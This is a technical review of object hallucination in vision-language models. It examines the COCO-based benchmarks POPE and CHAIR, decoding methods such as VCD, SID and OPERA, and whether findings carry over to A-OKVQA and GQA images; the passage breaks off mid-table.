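# Do findings about object hallucination in vision-language models hold outside COCO images?

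## Object hallucination and how it is measured on COCO images

Object hallucination occurs when a vision-language model, a language model that takes images as well as text as input, mentions an object that is not in the image. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from LLaVA-1.5, an openly available model that appears throughout this literature. When asked "Is there a traffic light in this image?" about a photograph that had none, the model answered yes and added that a man was standing on the back of a car near the traffic light.

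The term "object hallucination" covers only errors about whether an object is present. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) built the standard test for this error in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* and left wrong counts, attributes and positions to other work.

Researchers have studied object hallucination mostly on Microsoft COCO, a collection of everyday photographs labeled with eighty object categories. Most explanations of the error, and most decoding methods for reducing it, including VCD and OPERA, come from work on COCO. An effect found with one source of images and eighty category names may depend on the images, the names, or neither.

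### From an image to a sentence

LLaVA-1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, has an image encoder, a language model, and a small connector network between them. The encoder takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. As Vo (2026) explains in *From Pixels to Prompts*, it then turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and refines the vectors together, so that each one carries some information about the rest of the picture.

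The connector then converts these vectors to the format that the language model uses for words. In one version, described in *X-LLaVA* (2024), it converts 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers into 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper on the original LLaVA, calls the converted vectors visual tokens. They enter the language model as a sequence, like the words of the prompt.

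The model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\exp\big(\text{logit}(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})\big)}{\sum_w \exp\big(\text{logit}(w \mid v, x, y_{<t})\big)}$$

Here $v$ is the image, $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far, and $w$ runs over the vocabulary. The model adds one token to the text and repeats the computation, so a hallucinated word becomes part of the input for every later token.

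The two common ways to pick the token are greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one, and sampling, which draws one at random according to the probabilities. In an example from *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025), LLaVA-1.5 was asked "Is there a cell phone in the image?" and gave the correct answer, "No", a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Greedy decoding returns "No" every time, but sampling returns "Yes" about once in eleven tries. Published scores for the same model can differ for this reason alone. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced VCD, used sampling for its baseline.

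### COCO and its eighty categories

For *Microsoft COCO* (2014), Lin, Maire and colleagues gathered 328,000 photographs, mainly from Flickr. They searched mostly for pairs such as "dog + car", because a search for "dog" alone tends to return photographs in which the dog is large and centred. The resulting images show cluttered everyday scenes, with an average of 3.5 object categories and 7.7 individual objects per image.

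The COCO researchers began with 272 candidate categories, some of which came from children aged four to eight who named the things they saw around them. The researchers voted the list down to 91 and released outlines for 80. They left out the other 11 for several reasons: hat, shoe and eyeglasses were too numerous; mirror, window, door and street sign were ambiguous and hard to label; annotators confused plate and desk with bowl and dining table; and blender and hair brush were too rare. COCO's 80-category labels therefore can't be used to check whether a door or hat that a model mentions is in the image.

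COCO became the usual testbed because its images are labeled thoroughly. Kaul and colleagues point out that counting false reports of objects requires knowing which objects are absent. In many datasets, a missing label for "chair" may only mean that nobody looked for chairs. For COCO, Lin and colleagues had eight workers check each image, and a category went on to the next stage if even one worker marked it. If each worker has a 50% chance of noticing an object, the probability that all eight miss it is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. Lin and colleagues estimated that the procedure found over 99% of the categories present.

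That estimate concerns categories rather than individual objects. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated the 5,000 images of a COCO validation set and labelled 51,487 objects, 40% more than the original 36,781. Much of the difference consists of small, half-hidden or tightly packed objects. Labelling one more book on a shelf of labelled books does not change the answer to "Is there a book in the image?", so we can infer little from the increase about errors in a test of presence.

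### POPE, the yes/no poll

POPE, short for Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, is the test that Li and colleagues built from these labels. The construction runs as follows.

1. Draw 500 images at random from COCO's validation set, using only images with more than three labelled objects.
2. For each image, take three objects that have a label and put each into the template "Is there a … in the image?". The correct answer is "Yes".
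3. Take three categories that have no label in that image and put them into the same template. The correct answer is "No".

The absent objects come from one of three settings:

- **Random:** any categories without a label in the image.
- **Popular:** the categories most frequent in the whole dataset, among those absent from the image.
- **Adversarial:** the absent categories that most often appear together with the objects in the image.

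Each setting has 3,000 questions, half of them about present objects. In a copy of the poll on Hugging Face, the adversarial questions for one winter scene are about three present objects (a snowboard, a person and skis) and three absent ones (a backpack, a car and a dog). In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) note that the questions about present objects are the same in all three settings. Any difference in difficulty between the settings therefore comes from the absent objects. Li and colleagues also built versions of the poll from the images of two question-answering datasets, A-OKVQA and GQA. With these, the poll covers three datasets in three settings each, for a total of 27,000 questions.

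The popular and adversarial settings are based on a finding that models often hallucinate objects that are frequent in COCO or that often appear there with objects in the image. When Li and colleagues examined image descriptions by four models, 42% to 55% of the hallucinated objects belonged to COCO's ten most frequent categories. In images with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten categories that most often accompany a dining table in COCO. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) reports the same pattern for a newer set of questions on COCO images. Accuracy is high for present objects and for random absent ones, but drops for absent objects that usually co-occur in COCO with what is in the picture.

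### Scores on a balanced poll

Two numbers describe a model's behaviour on one cell of the poll. The hit rate $H$ is the share of "Yes" answers among questions about present objects, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of "Yes" answers among questions about absent objects. Because half of the questions concern present objects, the usual scores follow directly:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{H + (1 - F)}{2}, \qquad \text{yes rate} = \frac{H + F}{2}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2H}{1 + H + F}$$

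Precision is the share of "Yes" answers that are correct, and $F_1$ is the harmonic mean of precision and the hit rate. The counts Neuhaus and Hein publish for two models show how these scores work.

| Model and setting | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | F1 | Yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B, random | 93.5% | 4.0% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 48.7% |
| InternVL2.5-26B, adversarial | 93.5% | 24.1% | 84.7% | 85.9% | 58.8% |
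| PaliGemma2-3B, random | 79.7% | 0.7% | 89.5% | 88.4% | 40.2% |
| PaliGemma2-3B, adversarial | 79.7% | 4.3% | 87.7% | 86.6% | 42.0% |
| "Yes" to every question | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 100% |

InternVL2.5-26B is five points more accurate than PaliGemma2-3B in the random setting and three points less accurate in the adversarial one. It readily answers "Yes", which lowers its accuracy only slightly when the absent objects are arbitrary but considerably when they are plausible. F1 also favours "Yes", since a model that always answers "Yes" scores 66.7% and one that always answers "No" scores zero, though both are 50% accurate. In 2023, one of the models that Li and colleagues tested, MultiModal-GPT, answered "Yes" to every question in two of the three settings. The correct yes rate is 50%, but a coin toss achieves that too, so a yes rate near 50% only means that misses and false alarms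 are about equally common.

The labels behind these scores contain errors. Neuhaus and Hein had two people re-examine all 500 COCO images used in POPE. Of the objects labelled as present, 9.3% were absent (a scooter was labelled as a motorcycle, for instance) and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Of those labelled as absent, 1.7% were visible and 4.3% were ambiguous. COCO's labels are therefore more reliable for absent objects than for present ones, which suits a test of hallucination. The errors still affect close comparisons between models. With corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth place among seventeen models by average F1.

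The even mix of questions is also artificial, since a typical COCO image lacks more than seventy of the eighty categories. Kaul and colleagues ran the poll for every category on every image of a 5,000-image validation set. LLaVA-1.5's precision fell from 81.9% on POPE to 58.7%, and they concluded that POPE severely underestimates hallucination. POPE does undercount false alarms, because it leaves out most of the questions a model could get wrong. But the questions it includes are much harder than average, so its false-alarm rate is higher. Their POPE figures imply a rate of about 20%, while a precision of 58.7% on the full poll, with some twenty absent objects for each present one, corresponds to a rate of two or three per cent.

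### CHAIR, the caption measure

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) is older than POPE and applies to free text. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined it in two versions, one per sentence and one per object mention:

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}$$

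A program searches each caption for the names of COCO's eighty object categories and a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as "person". It then compares the matches with the objects in COCO's labels and in the captions that people wrote for the same image. For a photograph of a woman on the phone, with no bench in it, one model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." The caption mentions three COCO objects, one of them hallucinated, so CHAIR_i is 1/3 and CHAIR_s is 1. A second model wrote only that a woman is talking on a cell phone, and scored zero on both. For the two captions together, CHAIR_s is 1/2 and CHAIR_i is 1/5. Later studies usually treat a whole description as one unit in CHAIR_s, however many sentences it has.

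Longer texts give a model more chances to hallucinate an object, which can raise its CHAIR score. When Li and colleagues changed the prompt from "Generate a short caption of the image" to "Provide a brief description of the given image", the original LLaVA's average output grew from 64 to 91 words and its CHAIR_s rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. CHAIR is still used despite this, for example in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), which applies it to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens.

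Word matching also causes errors. Kaul and colleagues note that CHAIR counts "toilet seat" as a chair, and that it counts "customers" and "shoppers" as hallucinated people when a description says a fruit display would look inviting to them. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026) keeps the eighty categories but drops loose synonyms such as "table", "seat" and "container". Even with such repairs, CHAIR needs a word list. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) points out that CHAIR requires a predefined set of categories, so an invented object outside that set does not affect the score.

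### Ways of leaving COCO

There is good reason to suspect that results depend on COCO, because much of the models' training data is built from it. LLaVA's developers made its training conversations by giving COCO's object boxes and captions to a text-only version of GPT-4, and Li and colleagues note that most training sets of this type start from COCO. The object frequencies that define POPE's harder settings therefore roughly match those in the models' training data. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models tend to hallucinate at a higher rate on Objects365, a collection with a larger vocabulary, than on COCO.

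An experiment can go beyond COCO by changing the images, the object categories or the wording of the question. Using new images with COCO's categories tests whether an effect depends on COCO's photographs. The A-OKVQA and GQA splits seem to do this, but how new their images are depends on where they came from.

Researchers can test new object categories on the same COCO images. *When Prompts Override Vision* does this by adding objects outside COCO's eighty categories that a detection program found in the images. Tests on Objects365 change both the images and the categories, so a different score there is not enough to tell which change caused it.

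Li and colleagues tried four wordings of the POPE question on the original LLaVA, including "Can you see a … in the image?", and took the narrow range of F1 scores, 66.7% to 68.7%, as a sign that the poll is stable. But with the standard wording LLaVA answered "Yes" to at least 95% of the questions, and a model that always answers "Yes" scores 66.7% under any wording, so the experiment was unlikely to produce a wide range of scores.

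Asking for a free description is a bigger change. Li and colleagues found that the two formats agreed closely. In the poll, the model InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects, and none of them appeared in its captions. But the captions averaged about eight words, so there was little chance of a contradiction. Kaul and colleagues compared eleven models on long descriptions of COCO images and on POPE. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

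## How contrastive decoding and OPERA change a model's output

VCD, ICD, SID, AvisC and OPERA are methods for reducing hallucination that need no further training and only change how the model picks each token. The first four are forms of contrastive decoding. They run the model a second time on a degraded input, which is called the reference branch, and subtract the resulting logits from the normal ones. The idea comes from text generation, where researchers subtracted a weak "amateur" model's predictions from a stronger model's. OPERA changes the search for the best sequence of tokens, without a reference branch, and is mainly used for long descriptions.

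### The contrastive rule

Let $\ell(w)$ be the normal logit of a possible next token $w$, and $r(w)$ its logit in the reference branch. Leng and colleagues compute the adjusted logit for VCD as

$$\tilde{\ell}(w) = (1+a)\,\ell(w) - a\,r(w) = \ell(w) + a\,\Delta(w), \qquad \Delta(w) = \ell(w) - r(w)$$

The number $a$ sets the strength of the contrast, and $a = 0$ gives ordinary decoding. In the second form, each token gets a bonus proportional to its gap $\Delta(w)$, the amount its logit drops when the input is degraded.

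Suppose a true object $T$ competes with a false object $F$ for the next word. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, subtract one adjusted logit from the other to find how far the contrast moves the true object's lead:

$$\big[\tilde{\ell}(T) - \tilde{\ell}(F)\big] - \big[\ell(T) - \ell(F)\big] = a\,\big(\Delta(T) - \Delta(F)\big)$$

The contrast therefore raises the true object's score relative to the false object's only if the true object has the larger gap. If the gaps are equal, the difference between the scores stays the same, and if the true object's gap is smaller, its relative score falls. Raising $a$ makes the shift larger but never reverses its direction.

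In this example, a street photograph shows a bicycle but no car, and $a = 1$. The numbers are invented, and the probabilities below are calculated over only the words "bicycle" and "car".

| Case | Word | Normal logit | Reference logit | Gap | Adjusted logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast helps | bicycle (true) | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| | car (false) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| Contrast harms | bicycle (true) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
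| | car (false) | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 |

In the first case, the model favours "car" because streets usually have cars. Degrading the image hardly changes the score for "car" but removes the evidence for the bicycle, so the contrast raises the probability of "bicycle" from 38% to 82%. In the second case, a row of bins looks like a car, but the text so far mentions a helmet, which suggests a bicycle even without the image. Degrading the image mostly lowers the score for "car", so the contrast reduces the probability of "bicycle" from 62% to 18%. Contrastive decoding favours words that depend on the intact input, whether or not they are right. It can therefore correct errors that come from expecting the usual objects in a scene and reinforce errors that come from misreading the image.

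Both cases occur in practice. Chen and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 multiple-choice questions about COCO images and compared the logits with and without SID. Where SID corrected a wrong answer, the gap between the two logits averaged +2.05 for the true object and −0.64 for its strongest false rival, so the true object gained 2.69 relative to that rival. Where SID turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the gaps were −0.76 and +1.52, so the true object lost 2.28 relative to its rival.

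In a yes/no poll, the competing tokens are "Yes" and "No". To be useful, the reference branch must favour "Yes" when the object is absent and "No" when it is present. If it favours "No" in both cases, the contrast pushes every answer towards "Yes", raising the false-alarm rate along with the hit rate. Yin and colleagues report this bias towards "No" in the reference branches of VCD and SID.

### Four reference branches

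**VCD** (Visual Contrastive Decoding) adds noise to the image. It borrows the procedure from diffusion models, a type of image generator. Each step shrinks the pixel values a little and adds fresh random noise $\epsilon_t$:

$$v_t = \sqrt{1-\gamma}\;v_{t-1} + \sqrt{\gamma}\;\epsilon_t$$

With enough steps, the picture becomes indistinguishable from noise. Leng and colleagues used 999 steps on POPE and 500 on their other tests, with $a = 1$.

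They attribute object hallucination to statistical bias, which is what the model has learned from its training images about which objects are common and which appear together, and to the language prior, which is what the language model has learned from text. They argue that noise strengthens both, so the reference branch shows what the model would output if it relied more on these learned patterns. When they added noise to a picture of a black banana, the probability of "black" fell and the models came to favour "yellow" and "green". Their evidence on statistical bias comes entirely from COCO's validation images, where noise made models hallucinate more of the dataset's frequent objects and more of the objects that often appear with a dining table.

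**ICD** (Instruction Contrastive Decoding) changes the instruction and leaves the image alone. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) put a misleading role before the instruction, such as "You are a confused object detector". They worked with MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which use a Q-Former, a small network that condenses the image into 32 visual tokens. InstructBLIP's Q-Former also reads the instruction, so a misleading one can change what the language model learns about the image. LLaVA-1.5 has no Q-Former, and Chen and colleagues instead put the misleading text in its system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's question.

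Wang and colleagues argue that a prefix giving the model a misleading role makes the match between image and text less certain, and that the model then falls back on objects that often occur together. On COCO images, InstructBLIP did hallucinate more with such a prefix. But it also hallucinated more with encouraging prefixes, which were meant to make the match more certain, and this fits their explanation poorly.

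Their formula also differs from VCD's. It subtracts $\lambda$ times the reference logit from the normal logit, without the factor $(1+a)$. Since

$$(1+a)\,\ell(w) - a\,r(w) = (1+a)\Big[\ell(w) - \tfrac{a}{1+a}\,r(w)\Big],$$

the two versions rank tokens identically when $\lambda = a/(1+a)$. VCD's setting of $a = 1$ corresponds to $\lambda = 0.5$, so the same number means a stronger contrast in ICD's formula than in VCD's. VCD's version also spreads the adjusted logits further apart, which makes sampling less random.

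**SID** (Self-Introspective Decoding) and **AvisC** (Attentional Vision Calibration) use attention weights to choose the visual tokens for the reference branch. In each layer of a language model, several attention heads compute these weights, which determine how much each earlier token, including each visual token, contributes to the current one.

*Self-Introspective Decoding* (SID; Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the visual tokens that receive the least attention in the model's second run. In LLaVA-1.5, this run starts with the whole image. After the third layer, SID takes the attention that each visual token receives from the current position and averages it over all heads. Only the 10% of visual tokens with the lowest averages, about 58 of 576, go on to the remaining layers. SID repeats this selection for every word. In InstructBLIP, it selects the tokens after the fifth layer.

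Huo and colleagues designed SID in response to VCD and ICD. They argue that noise over a whole image produces aimless errors, and observed that models given ICD's misleading role often refuse to describe the image. They wanted the reference branch to make errors that fit the scene. Removing all visual tokens after the first layer worked less well because it left too little of the scene. Removing tokens only in late layers had almost no effect because the model had already processed the image. SID is also faster than VCD because its second run handles fewer tokens. On one part of POPE, LLaVA-1.5 took 494 seconds with ordinary decoding, 904 with VCD and 668 with SID.

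AvisC keeps the visual tokens with the highest weights. Woo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, noticed that models concentrate their attention on a few visual tokens even when every pixel of the image is the same. They call these blind tokens and hold that they draw attention away from tokens with useful detail. The method has three steps:

1. Rank the layers by how much attention they give to the image, and select from the top until the selected layers account for half of it.
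2. Average each visual token's attention over these layers and their heads. A token is blind if its average exceeds the mean of all visual tokens by more than one standard deviation.
3. Set all other visual tokens to zero, run the model on the blind ones, and subtract the resulting logits with $a = 2.5$ for LLaVA-1.5 or $a = 3$ for InstructBLIP.

SID and AvisC thus rest on nearly opposite views of attention. Huo and colleagues found that keeping only the most attended visual tokens preserved much of the model's ability, while keeping only the least attended ones gave close to 50% accuracy on yes/no questions. Woo and colleagues found that removing the blind tokens hardly changed the answer, while removing all the others often left "Yes" and "No" about equally likely. Both results can be true, because SID removes tokens only after the first layers have processed the whole image, while AvisC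 removes them before the first layer. Both groups report better POPE scores, so a better score is weak evidence for either view.

### The plausibility constraint

The contrastive rule has a side effect. Suppose "dog" has a normal logit of 8 and a reference logit of 6, and "zebra" has 1 and −9. With $a = 1$, the adjusted logits are 10 for "dog" and 11 for "zebra", although the normal run considered "zebra" about a thousand times less likely. To prevent this, Leng and colleagues allow only tokens that satisfy

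$$p(w) \;\geq\; \beta\,\max_{u}\,p(u)$$

where $p$ is the probability in the normal run, $u$ runs over the vocabulary, and $\beta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. All other tokens get probability zero. With the usual threshold of 0.1, a token must be at least a tenth as probable as the top one.

The constraint has a large effect on yes/no answers. In the cell-phone example, "No" has a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" has 8.8%. The cutoff is 0.1 × 91.2% = 9.12%, so "Yes" is excluded. Yin and colleagues point out that sampling then always returns "No", as greedy decoding would.

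If "Yes" and "No" are the only candidates, the constraint removes the less likely answer whenever its probability is below 1/11, or about 9.1%. Only one token is then left, so the reference branch has no influence. Contrast can therefore change an answer only when the model gave it a probability below about 91%.

The constraint uses only the normal run, so it can improve a sampled score even if the reference branch contributes nothing. Huo and colleagues tested VCD without the constraint on COCO questions. With sampling, LLaVA-1.5 had an accuracy of 84.9% in the random setting. VCD raised it to 87.7%, but VCD without the constraint lowered it to 83.3%. In the adversarial setting, the three figures were 78.7%, 80.9% and 76.2%. Leng and colleagues had observed that the constraint often leaves a single candidate when the model is confident, and they saw this as a safeguard against the side effects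 of contrast.

### The original claims for VCD

Leng and colleagues tested VCD on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL with all three POPE datasets. They reported gains of up to 5.8 points in accuracy and 7.4 points in F1, both for Qwen-VL in GQA's popular setting rather than on COCO. On the hallucination questions of MME, a broader yes/no benchmark, the largest improvement was 18%. They also had GPT-4V rate the models' free descriptions of images from LLaVA-Bench, a varied set of 24 that includes paintings and memes. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rating rose from 3.23 to 4.15 out of 10.

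The POPE gains are relative to sampling. A comparison with greedy decoding appears only in the supplement, for LLaVA-1.5 in the random setting.

| Decoding | Accuracy | Precision | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.1% | 97.3% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| Greedy with VCD | 88.5% | 91.8% | 84.6% | 7.6% |

The false-alarm rates were calculated from the precision and the hit rate. VCD raised accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 4.4 points for VCD with sampling in COCO's random setting. The gain came entirely from objects the model had previously missed. VCD more than tripled how often the model reported absent objects, the error it was meant to reduce. When Huo and colleagues repeated the greedy comparison on COCO, VCD lowered accuracy from 88.8% to 87.8% in the random setting and raised it from 79.3% to 80.9% in the adversarial setting.

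### OPERA

Contrastive decoding also becomes less effective as a description gets longer. *CRoPS* (Anand, Jha et al., 2026) measured how much a model's prediction for the next word changes without the image. The change shrinks sharply as the description grows, because the text already written provides much of the same information as the image. A reference branch with a missing or reduced image then predicts nearly the same words as the normal run, so subtracting it has little effect. *CRoPS* therefore also removes important text tokens from its reference branch.

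*OPERA* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) also starts from the growing influence of the text, but it acts on the attention between the text's words. It reports that many hallucinations begin shortly after a pattern in which the words following one token, often a full stop or a quotation mark, all give that token a high attention weight. In a table of attention weights, with a row for each word and a column for each token it attends to, this pattern looks like a bright vertical stripe.

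Huang and colleagues suggest that such a token summarizes the text before it and that later words rely on this summary. Because the summary cannot hold all the detail of the image, the model may fill in the rest from learned associations, such as mentioning cars because the previous sentence mentioned a road. They split descriptions of 5,000 COCO images at the summary tokens and found higher CHAIR scores in the later parts. But later parts are also further from the image in the sequence and follow more text, so the comparison does not show that the summary tokens cause the errors.

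OPERA builds on beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps those with the best total scores.

1. Keep five partial descriptions. For each, consider only the five most probable next tokens.
2. For each candidate token, take the attention weights among the most recently generated tokens, leaving out the image and the prompt. Use the largest weight from any head, rescale the weights to add up to 1, and multiply them by 50.
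3. For each token in this window, multiply together the weights that it receives from itself and from every later token. This is a product down one column of the table. The largest product is the penalty.
4. Subtract the penalty from the candidate's logit and continue with the five best texts.

If $\omega_{i,j}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $t$ is the latest token, the penalty is

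$$\phi = \max_{j}\;\prod_{i=j}^{t} 50\,\omega_{i,j}$$

Multiplying each weight by 50 separates strong columns from weak ones, because only weights above 2% become greater than 1 and increase the product. If a full stop receives a weight of 4% four times in a row, the product is 2⁴ = 16, and subtracting 16 from a logit practically rules the candidate out. With weights of 1%, the product is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, and subtracting it makes almost no difference.

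The stripe becomes visible only after several more words, and by then all five texts may contain the hallucination, so OPERA also has a rollback rule. It records which token had the largest column product at each recent step. If the same token had the largest product at least 15 times, the search returns to that token and chooses a different word to follow it. A rollback cannot go to an earlier position than previous ones. After five rollbacks to the same token, the search goes back one token further.

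Most of OPERA's reduction in hallucination comes from the penalty. For InstructBLIP, the penalty reduced CHAIR_s from 55.6% with plain beam search to 48.2%, and adding the rollback reduced it to 46.4%.

Huang and colleagues compared OPERA with greedy decoding, beam search, a restricted form of sampling, and DoLa, a method that contrasts the predictions of different layers. Their main test was CHAIR on detailed descriptions of 500 COCO images. They also reported the F1 on POPE, averaged over its three settings. In the table below, lower CHAIR_s and higher F1 are better.

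| Model | CHAIR_s: greedy | CHAIR_s: beam search | CHAIR_s: OPERA | POPE F1: greedy | POPE F1: beam search | POPE F1: OPERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 58.8% | 55.6% | 46.4% | 80.0% | 84.4% | 84.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.8% | 30.6% | 26.2% | 58.5% | 70.3% | 73.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.0% | 48.8% | 44.6% | 82.2% | 84.9% | 85.4% |
| Shikra | 55.8% | 50.4% | 36.2% | 81.1% | 82.5% | 82.7% |

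OPERA's headline result is an improvement of about 35% over DoLa for the model Shikra. For LLaVA-1.5, the model used in most later comparisons, OPERA lowered CHAIR_s by 4.2 points compared with beam search but by only 0.4 compared with greedy decoding. The advantage over greedy decoding was larger when descriptions were limited to 64 tokens, with CHAIR_s falling from 20.6% to 14.2%.

They also had GPT-4 compare descriptions with the detailed annotations of Visual Genome, another image dataset, and reported up to 30.4% fewer hallucinated sentences with OPERA than with greedy decoding. OPERA's descriptions in that test were slightly shorter than the others, which can itself reduce the number of errors. OPERA is also slow. On one part of POPE, Huo and colleagues measured 2,643 seconds for LLaVA-1.5 with OPERA, compared with 494 seconds with ordinary decoding.

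On POPE, most of OPERA's improvement over greedy decoding came from beam search, which added 2.7 points of F1 for LLaVA-1.5, while the rest of OPERA added 0.5. Huang and colleagues state that OPERA brings only "marginal gains" on answers of fewer than ten tokens, because the attention pattern takes time to appear. The rollback rule cannot apply to such answers, since it needs the same token to rank highest 15 times. In the random setting, Huo and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5's accuracy, averaged over POPE's three datasets, was 88.81% with greedy decoding and 88.85% with OPERA. Yes/no questions are therefore a poor test of whether OPERA works on images from outside COCO, and long descriptions of such images are a better one.

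## What the COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA questions have in common

Papers on decoding methods often report POPE results for COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA, as Leng and colleagues did for VCD. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2024) calls the three datasets "diverse sources". How much A-OKVQA and GQA add to a result on COCO depends on where their photographs and object labels come from.

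### The photographs

A-OKVQA is a set of about 25,000 questions that require common sense or outside knowledge. In *A-OKVQA*, Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers write the questions about 23,700 photographs, all from COCO, and kept COCO's 2017 division into training, validation and test sets. They used only training and validation images with more than three objects, because cluttered scenes make for better questions. Li and colleagues applied essentially the same filter when they chose COCO images for POPE, so the COCO and A-OKVQA splits are two samples of busy photographs from one collection. POPE replaces A-OKVQA's questions, which are the new part of that dataset, with "Is there a … in the image?".

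Only some of GQA's images come from COCO. Hudson and Manning (2019) used a program to generate 22 million questions from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people had described the objects, attributes and relations in each image. They report that Visual Genome's photographs come from COCO and Flickr. COCO's photographs also come mainly from Flickr, so even the GQA images outside COCO were taken from the same website.

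Published accounts of the overlap between Visual Genome and COCO differ. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (2017) reports that about 51,000 of Visual Genome's 108,000 images, or 47%, are also in COCO's caption dataset. But Krishna, Zhu and colleagues, who built Visual Genome, write in *Visual Genome* (2016) that all 108,249 images are in both COCO and YFCC100M, a large collection of Flickr images. These statements could both be true. COCO has 328,000 photographs, but its 2014 training and validation sets contain only about 123,000, so an image can belong to COCO without being in the part with public captions.

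The lower figure matters more because developers build training data from COCO's captioned images. If POPE's 500 GQA images are typical of Visual Genome, about 235 of them are captioned COCO images, but nobody seems to have counted how many actually are.

### What the models saw in training

Much of LLaVA's training data also comes from these datasets. For LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues supplemented the original LLaVA's COCO-based conversations with training questions from A-OKVQA and GQA and with data from Visual Genome, so neither of the additional splits tests the model on an unfamiliar kind of image. InstructBLIP was also trained on A-OKVQA, so Li and colleagues advise caution about its results on that dataset.

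It is less clear whether a model has seen the exact photographs in POPE. The code that Li and colleagues released takes POPE's COCO images from the 2014 validation set. In 2017, COCO's maintainers divided the same labelled photographs again and reduced the validation set from about 40,000 images to 5,000, so at least 35,000 of the earlier validation images moved into the training set. A-OKVQA follows the 2017 division, so its training questions may be about some of POPE's COCO images. POPE's A-OKVQA images come from the 2017 validation set, which makes them less likely than the COCO ones to have been in a model's training data.

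Hudson and Manning kept all questions about an image in the same GQA split, so training on GQA's training split does not expose a model to the validation images. Training on Visual Genome can expose a model to them, because Visual Genome also annotates those images.

Training on an image does not necessarily make POPE's questions about it easier. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took 500 photographs from COCO's 2017 training set and made a copy of each with one object covered by a black patch. They then asked about that object in POPE's wording. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" for 95.4% of the original images, but also for 51.0% of the masked ones. They conclude that models hallucinate more often on images seen in training. The 51.0% figure alone does not establish this, since the rest of a scene can suggest the hidden object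 even in an unfamiliar photograph, but it is a reason not to assume that training on an image lowers the false-alarm rate.

The overlap weakens the claim that A-OKVQA and GQA are new tests, but we can't infer from it whether the scores are too high or too low as a result.

### Human labels and SEEM labels

The splits differ more in their labels. For COCO, the POPE code collects object names from human-made outlines and captions. For A-OKVQA and GQA, Li and colleagues used SEEM, a program that divides an image into regions and names them. They warn that SEEM's own list of names may not match human annotations, but do not say how long the list is.

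POPE also does not use GQA's much larger vocabulary, because it takes the object names for GQA images from SEEM. GQA's own labels come from Visual Genome, where people named objects freely and labelled an average of 21 per image, compared with 7.7 in COCO. Hudson and Manning reduced these annotations to 2,690 classes of objects, attributes and relations. A good score on POPE's GQA split is no evidence that a model can handle the rarer objects in GQA.

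SEEM also affects which absent objects are chosen. The POPE code counts how often each object appears in the selected images and how often objects appear together. In the GQA split, the absent objects in the popular setting are therefore the ones SEEM labeled most often across those images. In the adversarial setting, they are the ones it most often labeled together with the objects present in the image.

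Later papers do not always make clear which labels they use. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) says only that the present objects in all three datasets come from "ground-truth data". *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses corrected labels for the COCO split and mentions no corrections for the other two. Comparing its COCO scores with its A-OKVQA and GQA scores therefore involves a difference in label quality as well as in images.

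Li and colleagues also built a version of the COCO poll with SEEM labels, which gives some idea of how much the source of the labels matters. The table below shows the adversarial setting, with false-alarm rates calculated from the published hit rates and yes rates.

| Images | Labels | InstructBLIP: accuracy | InstructBLIP: false-alarm rate | MiniGPT-4: accuracy | MiniGPT-4: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
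| COCO | Human | 74.4% | 44.6% | 66.6% | 50.1% |
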